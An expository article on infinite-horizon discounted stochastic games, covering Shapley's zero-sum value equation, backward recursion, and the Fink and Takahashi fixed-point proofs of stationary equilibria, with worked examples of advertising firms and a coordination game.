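# Solving for value functions and stationary strategies together in infinite-horizon discounted stochastic games

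## What a discounted stochastic game is, and two ways to solve it

A discounted stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, whose choices today affect both what they earn today and the situation they will face tomorrow. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists still use it to study competition between firms. For instance, Granja and Forte (2026) estimate games in which firms invest in research, quality and capacity. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists other uses, including advertising, pricing and fisheries management.

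### The model, with two firms in it

*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) gives an example that is still a good introduction. Several firms compete for one market, and the decisions they make each period change the probabilities of the conditions they will face in the next. We can take two firms and let each period be a quarter.

The *state* s is the condition of the market at the start of a quarter, either low demand or high demand, and both firms observe it. Each firm i then picks an *action* a_i without seeing the other's pick, and a is the pair of actions. The state and the actions determine each firm's *reward* r_i(s,a), which is its profit for the quarter, and the *transition probability* q(s'|s,a), which is the chance that the next quarter begins in state s'.

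In a made-up example, each firm earns 3 when demand is high and has no decision to make, and demand returns to low the next quarter. When demand is low, each firm earns 0 and may advertise at a cost of 1. Each firm that advertises adds one half to the probability of high demand next quarter, so demand is certain to be high if both advertise and stays low if neither does.

A firm values a reward less the longer it must wait for it. The *discount factor* δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies a reward once for each quarter of delay, so a firm's total is its reward now, plus δ times the next one, plus δ² times the one after that, and so on. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, this total cannot exceed M/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 3, that limit is 30. δ can be interpreted as impatience. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) gives another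 interpretation, in which the game stops after each stage with probability 1−δ and the players do not discount. Under that interpretation, δ = 0.9 means our market has a 10% chance of disappearing each quarter.

A firm may play a *mixed action*, which assigns a probability to each of its available actions. A *strategy* is a complete plan that may use everything that has happened so far. A *stationary strategy* uses only the current state and is the same at every date ("when demand is low, advertise with probability one half"). x_i(s) denotes the mixed action that player i's stationary strategy prescribes in state s, and x(s) denotes all the players' mixed actions there. Given everyone's strategies, player i's *value function* v_i(s) is the expected discounted total payoff that i collects from state s onwards.

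The solution concept comes from John Nash. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that at least one exists whenever each player has finitely many actions and every combination of actions gives each player a definite payoff. A *stationary equilibrium* extends this idea to the stochastic game. It is a profile of stationary strategies from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the starting state, even to a strategy that uses the whole history.

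### Backward recursion: the future is already known

Suppose that both firms know the market will close after some final quarter. They can then solve the game from the end.

The device that makes this work is the *one-stage game*. Fix a state s and suppose that someone hands over the *continuation values*, the numbers v_i(s') that each player can expect from each possible next state. The whole future then collapses into one number per player and state, and what remains is an ordinary game, played once, with payoffs

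r_i(s,a) + δ Σ_s' q(s'|s,a) v_i(s').

Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, calls this the auxiliary game, and it is the basic tool of the whole subject. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, write out the recursion that rests on it:

1. At the end, set each player's value to the terminal payoff, which is zero if nothing follows the last stage.
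2. Go back one stage. In every state, form the one-stage game with the values just computed as continuation values.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of that game. Nash's theorem guarantees one. It becomes the players' strategy for that state at that date.
4. Record each player's expected payoff in that equilibrium as the new value, and return to step 2.

At each pass the continuation values are fixed, and the only unknown is the profile of mixed actions. If a one-stage game has several Nash equilibria, the recursion must pick one, and different choices can lead to different solutions of the whole game.

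The construction checks only that no player gains by changing a single action at a single stage, but in a game with a last stage this also rules out gains from longer deviations. If a player departs from the prescribed strategy at several stages, returning to it at the latest of those stages does not lower the player's payoff. The same argument then applies to the next-latest departure, and so on until the player follows the prescribed strategy throughout. Adalat and colleagues conclude that the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, and that each player's action depends only on the current state and the time remaining.

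For the two firms the arithmetic is short. An advertising firm raises the chance of high demand by one half, whatever its rival does, so advertising brings it 0.5 × 0.9 × (v(high) − v(low)) in expected future profit. It advertises if this exceeds the cost of 1. Working back from the close gives:

| Quarters left | Future profit from advertising | Both firms, when demand is low | v(low) | v(high) |
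|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | do not advertise | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.35 | advertise | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.585 | do not advertise | 1.53 | 4.53 |
| 4 | 1.35 | advertise | 3.08 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 0.585 | do not advertise | 2.77 | 5.77 |

The pattern never ends. If both firms will advertise next quarter, low demand next quarter is not much worse than high demand, so advertising now is a waste. If neither will, low demand is much worse, so advertising now pays.

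### No last quarter: the future is part of the problem

If the market runs forever, step 1 of the recursion cannot begin, because there is no last quarter after which the values are known. A firm's continuation value is what it can expect from tomorrow on. That depends on how both firms will play from then on, which in turn depends on the values they will expect then.

One might hope to take a very long horizon and read off the strategies far from the end. In the example that fails: the firms' behaviour in low demand flips every quarter however long the horizon. (Firms that alternate in this way for ever are in fact in equilibrium, but their rule depends on the date, so it is not stationary.)

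A stationary solution has to make the continuation value and the value function one and the same object. The rewards and transition probabilities do not change with time, so under stationary strategies a firm in low demand has the same prospects in any quarter. Dropping the dates from the recursion leaves two conditions, which must hold together for every player i and every state s:

(A) x_i(s) maximises the expected value of r_i(s,a) + δ v_i(s'), given that the other players use x(s).

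(B) v_i(s) = the expected value of r_i(s,a) + δ v_i(s') when all players use x(s).

In both, the actions a follow the mixed actions and the next state s' follows q(s'|s,a). Condition (A) makes x(s) a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game at s. Condition (B) requires the payoffs from x in these one-stage games to equal the continuation values used to define them. Together, the conditions form the *joint fixed-point system*, whose unknowns are v and x. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, draw the same contrast for games with private information, where the backward recursion solves an equation in strategies alone and the infinite-horizon problem requires solving for values and strategies together.

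(A) and (B) are each easy to solve on their own. Given the strategies, (B) is a set of linear equations in the values, and Fink showed that it always has exactly one solution. Given the values, (A) is one ordinary game per state. The only difficulty is that the strategies and values depend on each other. In the example of the two firms, if neither ever advertises, the values are 0 in low demand and 3 in high demand, and at those values each firm would want to advertise. If both always advertise in low demand, the gap between the two states' values shrinks to about 2.1, and neither firm wants to advertise.

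A mixed strategy does solve the system. A firm randomises only if the expected gain from advertising equals its cost, which requires v(high) − v(low) = 1/0.45 = 20/9. If each firm advertises with probability p in low demand, a firm that does not advertise still gains 0.9 × (p/2) × (20/9) = p in expectation from its rival's advertising. Condition (B) then becomes v(low) = 0.9 v(low) + p, so v(low) = 10p. In high demand, v(high) = 3 + 0.9 v(low) = 3 + 9p. Hence v(high) − v(low) = 3 − p, and setting this equal to 20/9 gives p = 7/9, v(low) ≈ 7.78 and v(high) = 10.

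At those values a firm is indifferent about advertising whatever its rival does, so every pair of probabilities satisfies (A). Only the pair in which both firms advertise with probability 7/9 also satisfies (B). Solving for the values first and then the strategies would not have found this pair.

There are exactly two other solutions. In one, firm 1 always advertises in low demand and firm 2 never does. Both conditions hold again, with v(low) about 2.41 for firm 1 and 9.31 for firm 2, which free-rides on firm 1's advertising. The other solution swaps the firms.

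Backward recursion can reproduce a stationary solution, but only if it starts from the right terminal payoffs. If the market does close and the firms then receive 7.78 or 10, depending on the state, advertising with probability 7/9 is an equilibrium in every quarter, and the recursion returns the same two values at every step. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) shows that, when the state moves linearly and costs are quadratic, a suitable choice of terminal costs turns any stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game into an equilibrium of a finite one. *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2016) contains a matching lemma for games with private information. This method is useful in proofs because it lets an author apply results about finite games, but it doesn't help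 find the stationary equilibrium, which must already be known to choose the terminal payoffs.

### Two theorems about fixed points

A *fixed point* of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. The joint system has this form, since a pair (v, x) solves it if computing the best actions and resulting payoffs in the one-stage games can give back the same pair. Masayuki Takahashi built such a map in 1964, and according to *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021), its fixed points are pairs of values and stationary equilibrium strategies. Most of what is known about when fixed points exist comes from two general theorems.

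Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem concerns *contractions*, maps that multiply the distance between any two points by at most a fixed number below 1. On a complete space (roughly, one without missing points), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. With both firms' strategies fixed, discounting makes the map from continuation values to today's values a contraction. A change in the continuation values affects today's values only after multiplication by δ = 0.9, so about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth. The same holds if only the rival's strategy is fixed and a firm always takes its best action against it.

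The map is no longer a contraction when the values determine *both* firms' strategies. Suppose the gap between v(high) and v(low) rises from just below 20/9 to just above it. Both firms switch from not advertising to advertising, and the value of low demand jumps by 1. The jump comes from the rival's switch, which gives the firm extra future profit worth 1 at no cost to itself. The firm's own switch adds nothing, since the firm is indifferent at that point. A map with such a jump cannot be a contraction, and the map's three fixed points also rule this out. Shapley's 1953 games avoid the problem because their two players have exactly opposed interests, which makes the value function the unique fixed point of a contraction.

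Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem requires much less. It concerns *set-valued* maps, which send each point to a set of points, as a best-reply map must when several actions are equally good. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to its own image. Suppose the map sends each point of a set S in finite-dimensional Euclidean space to a subset of S, and S is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). A fixed point exists if every image is non-empty and convex and the map has a closed graph, meaning that if points xₙ converge to x, and members yₙ of their images converge to y, then y belongs to the image of x.

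The example of the two firms shows why convexity matters. If both firms always advertise with probability p in low demand, then, given the resulting values, advertising is the best reply when p is below 7/9 and not advertising is the best reply when p is above it. At exactly 7/9, every mixture is a best reply. The graph of best replies therefore drops from 1 to 0 along a vertical line at p = 7/9, and a firm's best reply can equal p only on that line. Without the mixtures, the graph would jump from 1 to 0, and no best reply would equal p.

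Kakutani's theorem proves only that a solution exists. The firms have three solutions, and the theorem neither selects one nor gives a procedure for finding any of them. As Sorin notes, the contraction theorem works on the space of payoffs and applies to games with two opposed players, while Kakutani's theorem works on the space of strategies and applies to all other games. Fink and Takahashi each used Kakutani's theorem in 1964 to prove that finite discounted games with any number of players have stationary equilibria.

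Three questions remain for games with more than two states, or with a continuum of them. The first is whether the joint system has a solution. The second is whether a solution is an equilibrium, since conditions (A) and (B) test one stage at a time, while a player in an infinite-horizon game can deviate forever. In the linear-quadratic case, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* notes that a fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. The third is how to find a solution, since recursion can cycle and Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a method.

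## 1953: two-player zero-sum games, where the value function is enough

Conditions (A) and (B) need not be solved together in the games of Shapley's 1953 paper, *Stochastic Games*. These games have two players and are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. A single function v therefore describes both players' prospects, since player 1 expects v(s) from state s and player 2 expects −v(s). This function satisfies an equation in which no strategies appear.

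### A chance of stopping instead of a discount factor

Shapley's paper has no discount factor. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, follows the original notation. Play moves among finitely many positions, or states. In each state, player 1 chooses a row of a matrix while player 2 chooses a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they cross (if the entry is negative, player 1 pays player 2). The two choices also determine the probability of moving to each state and the probability that the game stops. Shapley assumed that the probability of stopping is always positive.

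Let c be the smallest stopping probability in the game. Play continues past stage n with probability at most (1−c)ⁿ. If no payment exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total cannot exceed M + (1−c)M + (1−c)²M + …, which is M/c. This is the bound M/(1−δ) from the discounted model, with c replacing 1−δ.

Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the two models are equivalent. Multiplying every transition probability by δ and letting the game stop with the remaining probability, 1−δ, turns a discounted game into a stopping game. In a stopping game, the stopping probability may vary with the state and the actions, so the reverse conversion sets δ = 1−c, divides every transition probability by δ, and sends any leftover probability to an extra absorbing state with zero payoffs. Neither conversion changes the payoffs of the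 one-stage games, because δ and the transition probabilities appear in them only as a product. The rest of this section uses the discounted form.

### The equation

A *matrix game* is a single payoff matrix played once. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every matrix game has a *value*, written val. Player 1 has a mixed action that guarantees player 1 an average payoff of at least val whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a mixed action that keeps player 1's average payoff at or below val whatever player 1 does. These mixed actions are called *optimal*.

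The one-stage game at state s is a matrix game once someone supplies the continuation values. Shapley's equation requires its value to equal v(s) in every state:

v(s) = val[ r(s,i,j) + δ Σ_s' q(s'|s,i,j) v(s') ].

Here r is player 1's reward, i is the row and j is the column. The brackets enclose the whole matrix, with one entry for each pair (i,j).

The equation doesn't contain the strategies x(s), which were half of the unknowns in the joint system. Each matrix has optimal mixed actions, but we can write the equation without knowing them, because val is a single number that depends only on the entries. If player 2 has only one column in every state, val is the largest entry, and the equation becomes the one that Richard Bellman used for a single decision-maker. Sorin makes this comparison in *Classification and Basic Tools*.

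### Why there is exactly one solution

The proof relies on one fact about matrix games. If two matrices of the same shape differ by at most d in every entry, then their values differ by at most d.

To see this, suppose player 1 takes a mixed action that is optimal in B and uses it in C. In B it earns at least val B against every column. Each entry of C is at most d lower than the matching entry of B, so in C the action earns at least val B − d against every column. Hence val C is at least val B − d. Swapping the matrices shows that val B is at least val C − d.

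If two candidate value functions, v and w, differ by at most D in every state, then corresponding entries of their one-stage matrices at any state s differ by at most δD. The rewards are identical and cancel, leaving δ times the difference between an average of v and the same average of w. By the fact about matrices, the values of the two matrices also differ by at most δD.

The map that takes v to the right-hand side of Shapley's equation is called the *Shapley operator*. The last paragraph shows that it is a contraction with factor δ, so by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point, v*. Uniqueness also follows directly, because two solutions a distance D apart would satisfy D ≤ δD, so D = 0.

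Very little of this depends on the details of the model. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* notes that Shapley already knew how to handle stopping probabilities that vary with the state and the actions. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) still uses a contraction argument, for games in which either player may end play, the discount factor depends on the state, and the rewards may be unbounded.

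### Reading the strategies off the values

So far, v* is only the solution of an equation about one-stage games. We still have to show that it is the value of the infinite game and that stationary strategies achieve it.

In each state s, let player 1 choose a mixed action x*(s) that is optimal in the one-stage matrix built from v*, and use it every time play reaches s. Let player 2 do anything at all, including strategies that depend on the entire history. Sorin gives a short proof that player 1 still obtains at least v*(s) from any starting state s:

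1. At stage n, whatever has happened before, the expected value of r_n + δ v*(s_{n+1}) is at least v*(s_n). This holds because x*(s_n) is optimal in the one-stage matrix, whose value is v*(s_n).
2. Multiply this inequality by δⁿ⁻¹ and add up the inequalities for stages 1 to N. The v* terms cancel between neighbouring stages, apart from the first and the last.
3. The expected discounted reward over the N stages is therefore at least v*(s_1) − δᴺ times the expected value of v*(s_{N+1}).
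4. Let N grow. With finitely many states v* is bounded, so the last term goes to zero.

The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 has a stationary strategy that holds player 1's expected payoff to at most v*(s). So v*(s) is the value of the infinite game, and the two strategies form a stationary equilibrium. In zero-sum games, then, a player whose strategy passes the one-stage test cannot gain from a long deviation either.

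In Kalogiannis's account, Shapley's own proof uses the terminal payoffs that appeared earlier. If the game stops after t stages and pays the players v* of the state they reach, the stationary strategies earn exactly v*. The effects of removing this final payment and letting play continue both shrink to zero like (1−c)ᵗ as t grows.

Player 1 can also compute x* without predicting what player 2 will do and still be sure of at least v*. In a general game, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the other players depart from theirs. If each player has several optimal strategies, every pairing gives the same payoff, so the players don't need to coordinate.

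### Backward recursion converges from any terminal payoff

For zero-sum games, the backward recursion of the previous section repeatedly applies the Shapley operator. Given any terminal payoffs v_0, let v_n be the values of the one-stage games built from v_{n−1}. Then v_n is the value of the game with n stages to go. Each step multiplies the largest error, measured against the infinite-horizon values, by at most δ, so after n steps the error is at most δⁿ times the initial error.

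In a zero-sum game, the finite-horizon values converge to those of the infinite game as the horizon grows, whereas the two firms' recursion never converged. Any limit of the optimal finite-horizon strategies is also optimal in the infinite game.

The guarantee can still be weak if the players are patient. Suppose rewards are at most 3 in absolute value and the recursion starts from 0. With δ = 0.9, 76 steps are enough to bring the error below 0.01. With δ = 0.99, the guarantee requires over 1,000 steps. Raghavan warns that the method can be quite slow.

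The true error is unknown while the recursion is running, because it depends on v*, but the size of the last step gives a limit on it. If v_n differs from v_{n−1} by at most h, then v_n is within δh/(1−δ) of v*. If v_n is within η of v*, a player who always plays the optimal mixed actions of the matrices built from v_n gives up at most 2δη/(1−δ) compared with optimal play.

### An example with one live state

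Suppose a game has one nonterminal state and δ = 1/2. Each player has two actions. If both choose the same action, the game ends, and player 1 receives 2 if it was the first action or 1 if it was the second. If their choices differ, player 1 receives nothing and they play again. So player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid matching, especially on the first action.

Playing again is worth v to player 1, or v/2 after discounting, and Shapley's equation is

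v = val[[2, v/2], [v/2, 1]].

A two-by-two matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] in which neither player can do best with a single action has the value (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c). Here this gives v = (2 − v²/4)/(3 − v), which simplifies to 3v² − 12v + 8 = 0. The roots are 2 − 2/√3, about 0.8453, and 2 + 2/√3, about 3.15. Only the first solves Shapley's equation. At 3.15 the first row is better for player 1 in both columns, so player 1 would always play it. The formula therefore does not apply, and the value of the matrix is only about 1.58.

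When both players mix, Player 1 chooses the first action with probability (1 − v/2)/(3 − v), and Player 2 uses the same probability because the matrix is symmetric. The table shows the recursion from two different terminal payoffs.

| Stages to go | Value, from terminal payoff 0 | Player 1's probability of first action | Value, from terminal payoff 10 | Player 1's probability of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
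| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 3.286 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.286 | 1.643 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.272 | 0.977 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.269 | 0.871 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.268 | 0.850 | 0.265 |
| Limit | 0.8453 | 0.268 | 0.8453 | 0.268 |

With a terminal payoff of 10, player 1's behaviour is erratic at first because a mismatch just before the end is worth far more than a match. The effect nearly disappears within five steps.

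Player 1's limiting probability of picking the more lucrative action is exactly 2 − √3, or about 0.268. It is this low partly because player 2 is avoiding that action too, and player 1 has to give player 2 the same expected loss in both columns. The prospect of another round also lowers the probability, which is 1/3 in the last stage. Even so, player 1 could ignore the future, use 1/3 forever and still guarantee 0.8.

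Near the limit, each step leaves about a fifth of the error, well below the guaranteed bound of one half. An error in the continuation value matters only if the players' choices differ, which happens about 39% of the time under optimal play. Multiplying that probability by the discount factor, δ = 1/2, gives 0.196. In Raghavan's own example, play continues when the choices match and otherwise moves to a state with value zero. The discount factor is also 1/2, but play continues about 58% of the time, so each step leaves about 29% of the error.

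Shapley's recursion computes optimal mixed actions at every step but, as Raghavan remarks, makes no use of them. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp proposed a method that uses them. It takes player 2's optimal mixed actions for the current values, computes the most player 1 could earn if player 2 used them forever, and makes that the new value. In the example, starting from 0, this gives 1, then 6/7 (0.857), then 11/13 (0.846), so the third value is closer to the true value than the recursion's fourth. However, each round requires solving a complete one-player problem.

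### Rational data, irrational answer

All the numbers that define the example are rational, but the value and the optimal probabilities contain √3. Starting from 0, the recursion gives a fraction at every step (2/3, then 17/21, then 3239/3864), so even in exact arithmetic it gets arbitrarily close to the value without ever reaching it. The limit in Raghavan's example contains √13.

Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a similar game whose value is 1/(1 + √(1−δ)) when the rewards are scaled by 1−δ. The value is 2/3 when δ = 3/4 but irrational (about 0.586) when δ = 1/2, so the discount factor alone can determine whether the value is rational.

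A game has the *orderfield property* if at least one of its solutions can be reached from the data by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Raghavan lists several classes of games that have it, including those in which a single player controls all the transitions. In general, Shapley's equation multiplies player 1's probabilities by the unknown values, because player 1's action affects which state comes next. If only player 2 affects the next state, the continuation value for each of player 2's actions is the same whatever player 1 does. Player 1's probabilities add up to 1, so they drop out of that term, leaving no products of unknowns. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, then finds the values and player 1's strategy together.

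A finite game with one decision-maker and rational data always has rational values, because some optimal strategy uses a single action in each state and its values solve a system of linear equations. The irrationality in Shapley's games comes from both players having to randomise and both players' choices affecting the future.

### What goes wrong when interests are not opposed

The same equation may be ambiguous for the two firms if we replace val with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, because their game can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

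In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoff. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from x to x′ against y, so player 1's payoff at (x′, y) is at most that at (x, y). Player 2 cannot gain by switching from y′ to y against x′. Since player 2's loss is player 1's gain, player 1's payoff at (x′, y) is at least that at (x′, y′). Player 1 therefore gets at least as much at (x, y) as at (x′, y′), and the same argument with the equilibria swapped gives equality. If the players' interests were not opposed, the second step would not bound player 1's payoff.

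Consider a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.99 and the other loses 1. There are three equilibria. In one both cooperate, in another both defect, and in the third each player cooperates with probability about 0.99 and has an expected payoff of about 1.97.

If the lone defector's payoff rises from 1.99 to 2.01, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium has both players defecting, and each gets 0. This increase of 0.02 lowers the best equilibrium payoff by 2. In a stochastic game, these payoffs would include the continuation values, so a tiny change in v could cause the same drop.

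The contraction proof fails here because it depended on player 1 being able to keep an old strategy in a slightly different game and lose at most d, *whatever player 2 did*. In this game, a player who keeps cooperating loses 3 because the other player has switched to defecting. Sorin identifies the missing property as monotonicity, which means that increasing some of player 1's payoffs in a zero-sum game can never reduce the value.

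A fixed rule for picking one equilibrium would give the equation a definite right-hand side, but it doesn't restore the contraction. Suppose the rule always picks the equilibrium that is best for both players. When the lone defector's payoff rises above 2, only one equilibrium remains, and the equilibrium payoff still falls from 2 to 0.

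## 1964: n players, and strategies and values solved together

When the players' interests are not opposed, a one-stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the right-hand side of Shapley's equation in v alone is not uniquely defined. Two 1964 papers avoided this problem by treating the strategies as unknowns too. Fink wrote the first. Takahashi (1964) gave a second proof in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, a few pages later in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal, and described it as "closely related" to Fink's.

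The game has finitely many players, states and actions, so there is a largest reward in absolute value, again called M. Each player i has a discount factor δ_i below 1. These factors may differ between players, and δ without a subscript now means the largest of them. These assumptions are enough to guarantee that conditions (A) and (B) have a joint solution.

### Fink's proof

Fink's players minimise costs. The version here has them maximise rewards, which changes only the signs.

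Let x be any stationary profile. If the other players follow x, their mixed actions are part of player i's environment, and player i faces a one-person decision problem. Let f_i(s; x, y, v) be the expected value of r_i(s,a) + δ_i v_i(s') in state s when player i uses the mixed action y_i(s) and everyone else uses x. The proof has five steps.

1. Let T_x be the map that takes continuation values v to the best payoffs available against x, so that its entry for player i and state s is the maximum of f_i(s; x, y, v) over y_i(s). This map is a contraction. If v and w differ by at most D, player i can keep the mixed action that is best under v and lose at most δ_i D when the continuation values are w instead. The same holds with v and w swapped, so the maxima differ by at most δD. By Banach's theorem, T_x has exactly one fixed point, β(x). It lists the most that each player could earn from each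 state if the others kept to x.

2. No β(x) exceeds M/(1−δ) in absolute value. As before, this is the limit on any discounted total of rewards of at most M, and it is the same for every x.

3. β(x) varies continuously with x. Let E be the largest difference between β(x') and β(x), and let e be the largest difference between the results of applying T_x' and T_x to the same values β(x). Then E ≤ δE + e, so E ≤ e/(1−δ). As x' approaches x, e goes to zero, and therefore so does E. (Fink reaches the same conclusion with convergent sequences and the bound from step 2.)

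4. Let φ(x) be the set of profiles y in which every y_i(s) attains the maximum in step 1 when the continuation values are β(x). This set is non-empty because a best mixed action always exists. It is closed, and it is convex because f_i is linear in y_i(s), so any average of two best mixed actions is also best.

5. The graph of φ is closed. Suppose xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to φ(xₙ). Then f(xₙ, yₙ, β(xₙ)) = β(xₙ) for every n. Both sides are continuous, so in the limit f(x, y, β(x)) = β(x), which means that y belongs to φ(x).

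A stationary profile consists of one list of probabilities for each player in each state, so the set of all stationary profiles is non-empty, compact and convex. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a profile x that belongs to φ(x). Each player's strategy in x is a best reply in the one-stage games built from β(x), which is condition (A). Putting y = x in the equality from step 5 gives β(x) = f(x, x, β(x)), which is condition (B).

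The contraction argument failed in the previous section but works here because x fixes the opponents' strategies. Their reactions enter only at the last step, which uses Kakutani's theorem and so does not need a contraction.

Fink adds that the proof still works if each player must choose mixed actions from a closed convex set. For example, a contract could oblige a firm to advertise with probability at least one tenth. The proof would fail if players could not mix, because step 4 would lose its convexity. Even games in which players never move at the same time can need mixing. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, recall that Shapley found optimal strategies without randomisation for zero-sum games where only one player has a choice in each state. They also cite a two-player example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman that is not zero-sum. Each player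 controls a single state with two actions, and the game's only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

### Fink's map in the market with two firms

In the advertising example, each firm chooses only its probability of advertising when demand is low. Suppose firm 2 advertises with probability p. Firm 1's best attainable value in low demand, its entry in β(x), rises continuously with p, from about 2.41 at p = 0 to 7.78 at p = 7/9 and 9.31 at p = 1. Firm 1's best reply is to advertise if p < 7/9 and not to advertise if p > 7/9. At p = 7/9, every mixture is a best reply.

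Firm 2's replies to firm 1 follow the same rule. A profile belongs to its own image if each firm's probability is a best reply to the other's, which happens at exactly the three solutions the first section found by hand.

In that section, the value of low demand also jumped by 1 when the gap between the two states' values crossed 20/9. Fink's β has no such jump because it is computed with firm 2's strategy held fixed. The discontinuity appears instead in the best replies, where Kakutani's theorem can handle it.

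### Takahashi's map on pairs

The unknown in Takahashi's proof is the pair (v, x) of values and strategies, so the values are not solved for first. The map sends (v, x) to every pair (w, y) in which each w_i(s) is the best payoff player i can get against x in the one-stage game at s with continuation values v, and each y_i(s) is a mixed action that attains that payoff. In Fink's notation, w is T_x v, so Takahashi applies T_x once to the values in the pair, while Fink in effect applies it infinitely often.

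Kakutani's theorem needs a compact set, and the set of all value functions is not compact. Takahashi therefore restricted values to an interval that the map cannot leave. In discounted notation, the interval is [−L, L], where L = M/(1−δ) and M bounds the absolute value of the rewards. A reward plus a discounted continuation value is then at most M + δL = L in absolute value. (Takahashi's own model, like Shapley's, has a positive probability of stopping at every stage instead of discount factors.) *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* restates the construction with rewards multiplied by 1−δ, which changes the interval to [−M, M].

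The images are convex because w is a single point and the best mixed actions form a convex set. The graph is closed because the maximum is continuous and limits of best replies are themselves best replies. At a fixed point (v, x), x is a best reply to itself under v, and v is the payoff from those best replies, so conditions (A) and (B) hold.

Takahashi's theorem also covers more games than Fink's because it allows a player to have infinitely many actions. These actions must form a compact set, and the rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously with them. For example, a firm could choose any advertising budget between zero and some maximum. A mixed action over such a set is a probability distribution that a finite list of numbers generally cannot describe, so Takahashi used Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

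### Three maps with the same fixed points

Sorin gives a third version. Like Fink's, it keeps only the strategies as the unknown, but it uses different continuation values. Let γ(x) be the players' payoffs when everyone follows x, which solve the linear equations in (B). Sorin's map sends x to the profiles that are best replies to x in the one-stage games with continuation values γ(x).

| Version | Unknown | Continuation values in the one-stage games |
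|---|---|---|
| Fink | x | β(x), the most each player could earn against x |
| Sorin | x | γ(x), what each player earns if everyone follows x |
| Takahashi | (v, x) | v, whatever the pair contains |

The three sets of continuation values usually differ, because a player whose strategy in x is not a best reply could earn more than they do under x. They coincide at a fixed point of any of the maps. In Takahashi's version, a fixed point satisfies v = T_x v, whose only solution is v = β(x). In Sorin's, γ(x) is the best payoff available against x when the continuation values are γ(x), so γ(x) solves the same equation and equals β(x). In Fink's, β(x) satisfies the linear equations whose only solution is γ(x). A profile that is a fixed point for one map is therefore a fixed point for all three, with the same values.

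Hansen and Nie restate Takahashi's map for games in which one player moves at a time and note that its fixed points correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria. The joint system does not state this directly, because (A) and (B) consider one stage at a time, while an equilibrium must withstand any deviation. Takahashi's model allows only stationary strategies, so the proof compares x only with other stationary strategies. Sorin removes this restriction with the summation argument that worked for Shapley's games.

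Let (v, x) be a solution, and suppose that everyone except player i follows x. By (A), whatever player i does at stage n and whatever happened earlier, the expected value of r_n + δ_i v_i(s_{n+1}) is at most v_i(s_n). Summing over the stages as before shows that player i cannot get more than v_i(s_1), which by (B) is the payoff from following x. The leftover term in the sum vanishes because v_i is bounded when there are finitely many states. So in finite games every solution of the joint system is a stationary equilibrium. When there are infinitely many states, the values may be unbounded, and the leftover term may not vanish.

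The converse is easier. If x is a stationary equilibrium and v is its payoff, (B) holds automatically. If (A) failed in some state, some player could gain by choosing a better action there once and then returning to x.

### A coordination game with three solutions

Any ordinary game becomes a stochastic game with one state if the players repeat it forever. The following example has two players and δ = 1/2. Each player receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

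There is only one state, so the continuation value is the same whatever the players do. Each entry of the one-stage game is the reward plus the same v/2, which doesn't change anyone's best replies. A player whose opponent chooses A with probability q expects a reward of 2q from A and 1−q from B. A is better if q is above 1/3, B is better if q is below 1/3, and the player is indifferent at exactly 1/3.

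Condition (A) therefore allows three profiles. Condition (B) is v = u + v/2, where u is the expected reward per stage, so v = 2u.

| Probability that each player chooses A | Expected reward per stage | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The contraction still holds as long as the strategies do not change. If both players always choose A, the map v → 2 + v/2 converges to 4 from any starting value, and if both always choose B, the map v → 1 + v/2 converges to 2. If the opponent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, a player's best reply is A, which earns an average of 1 per stage. Applying T_x repeatedly from 0 then gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

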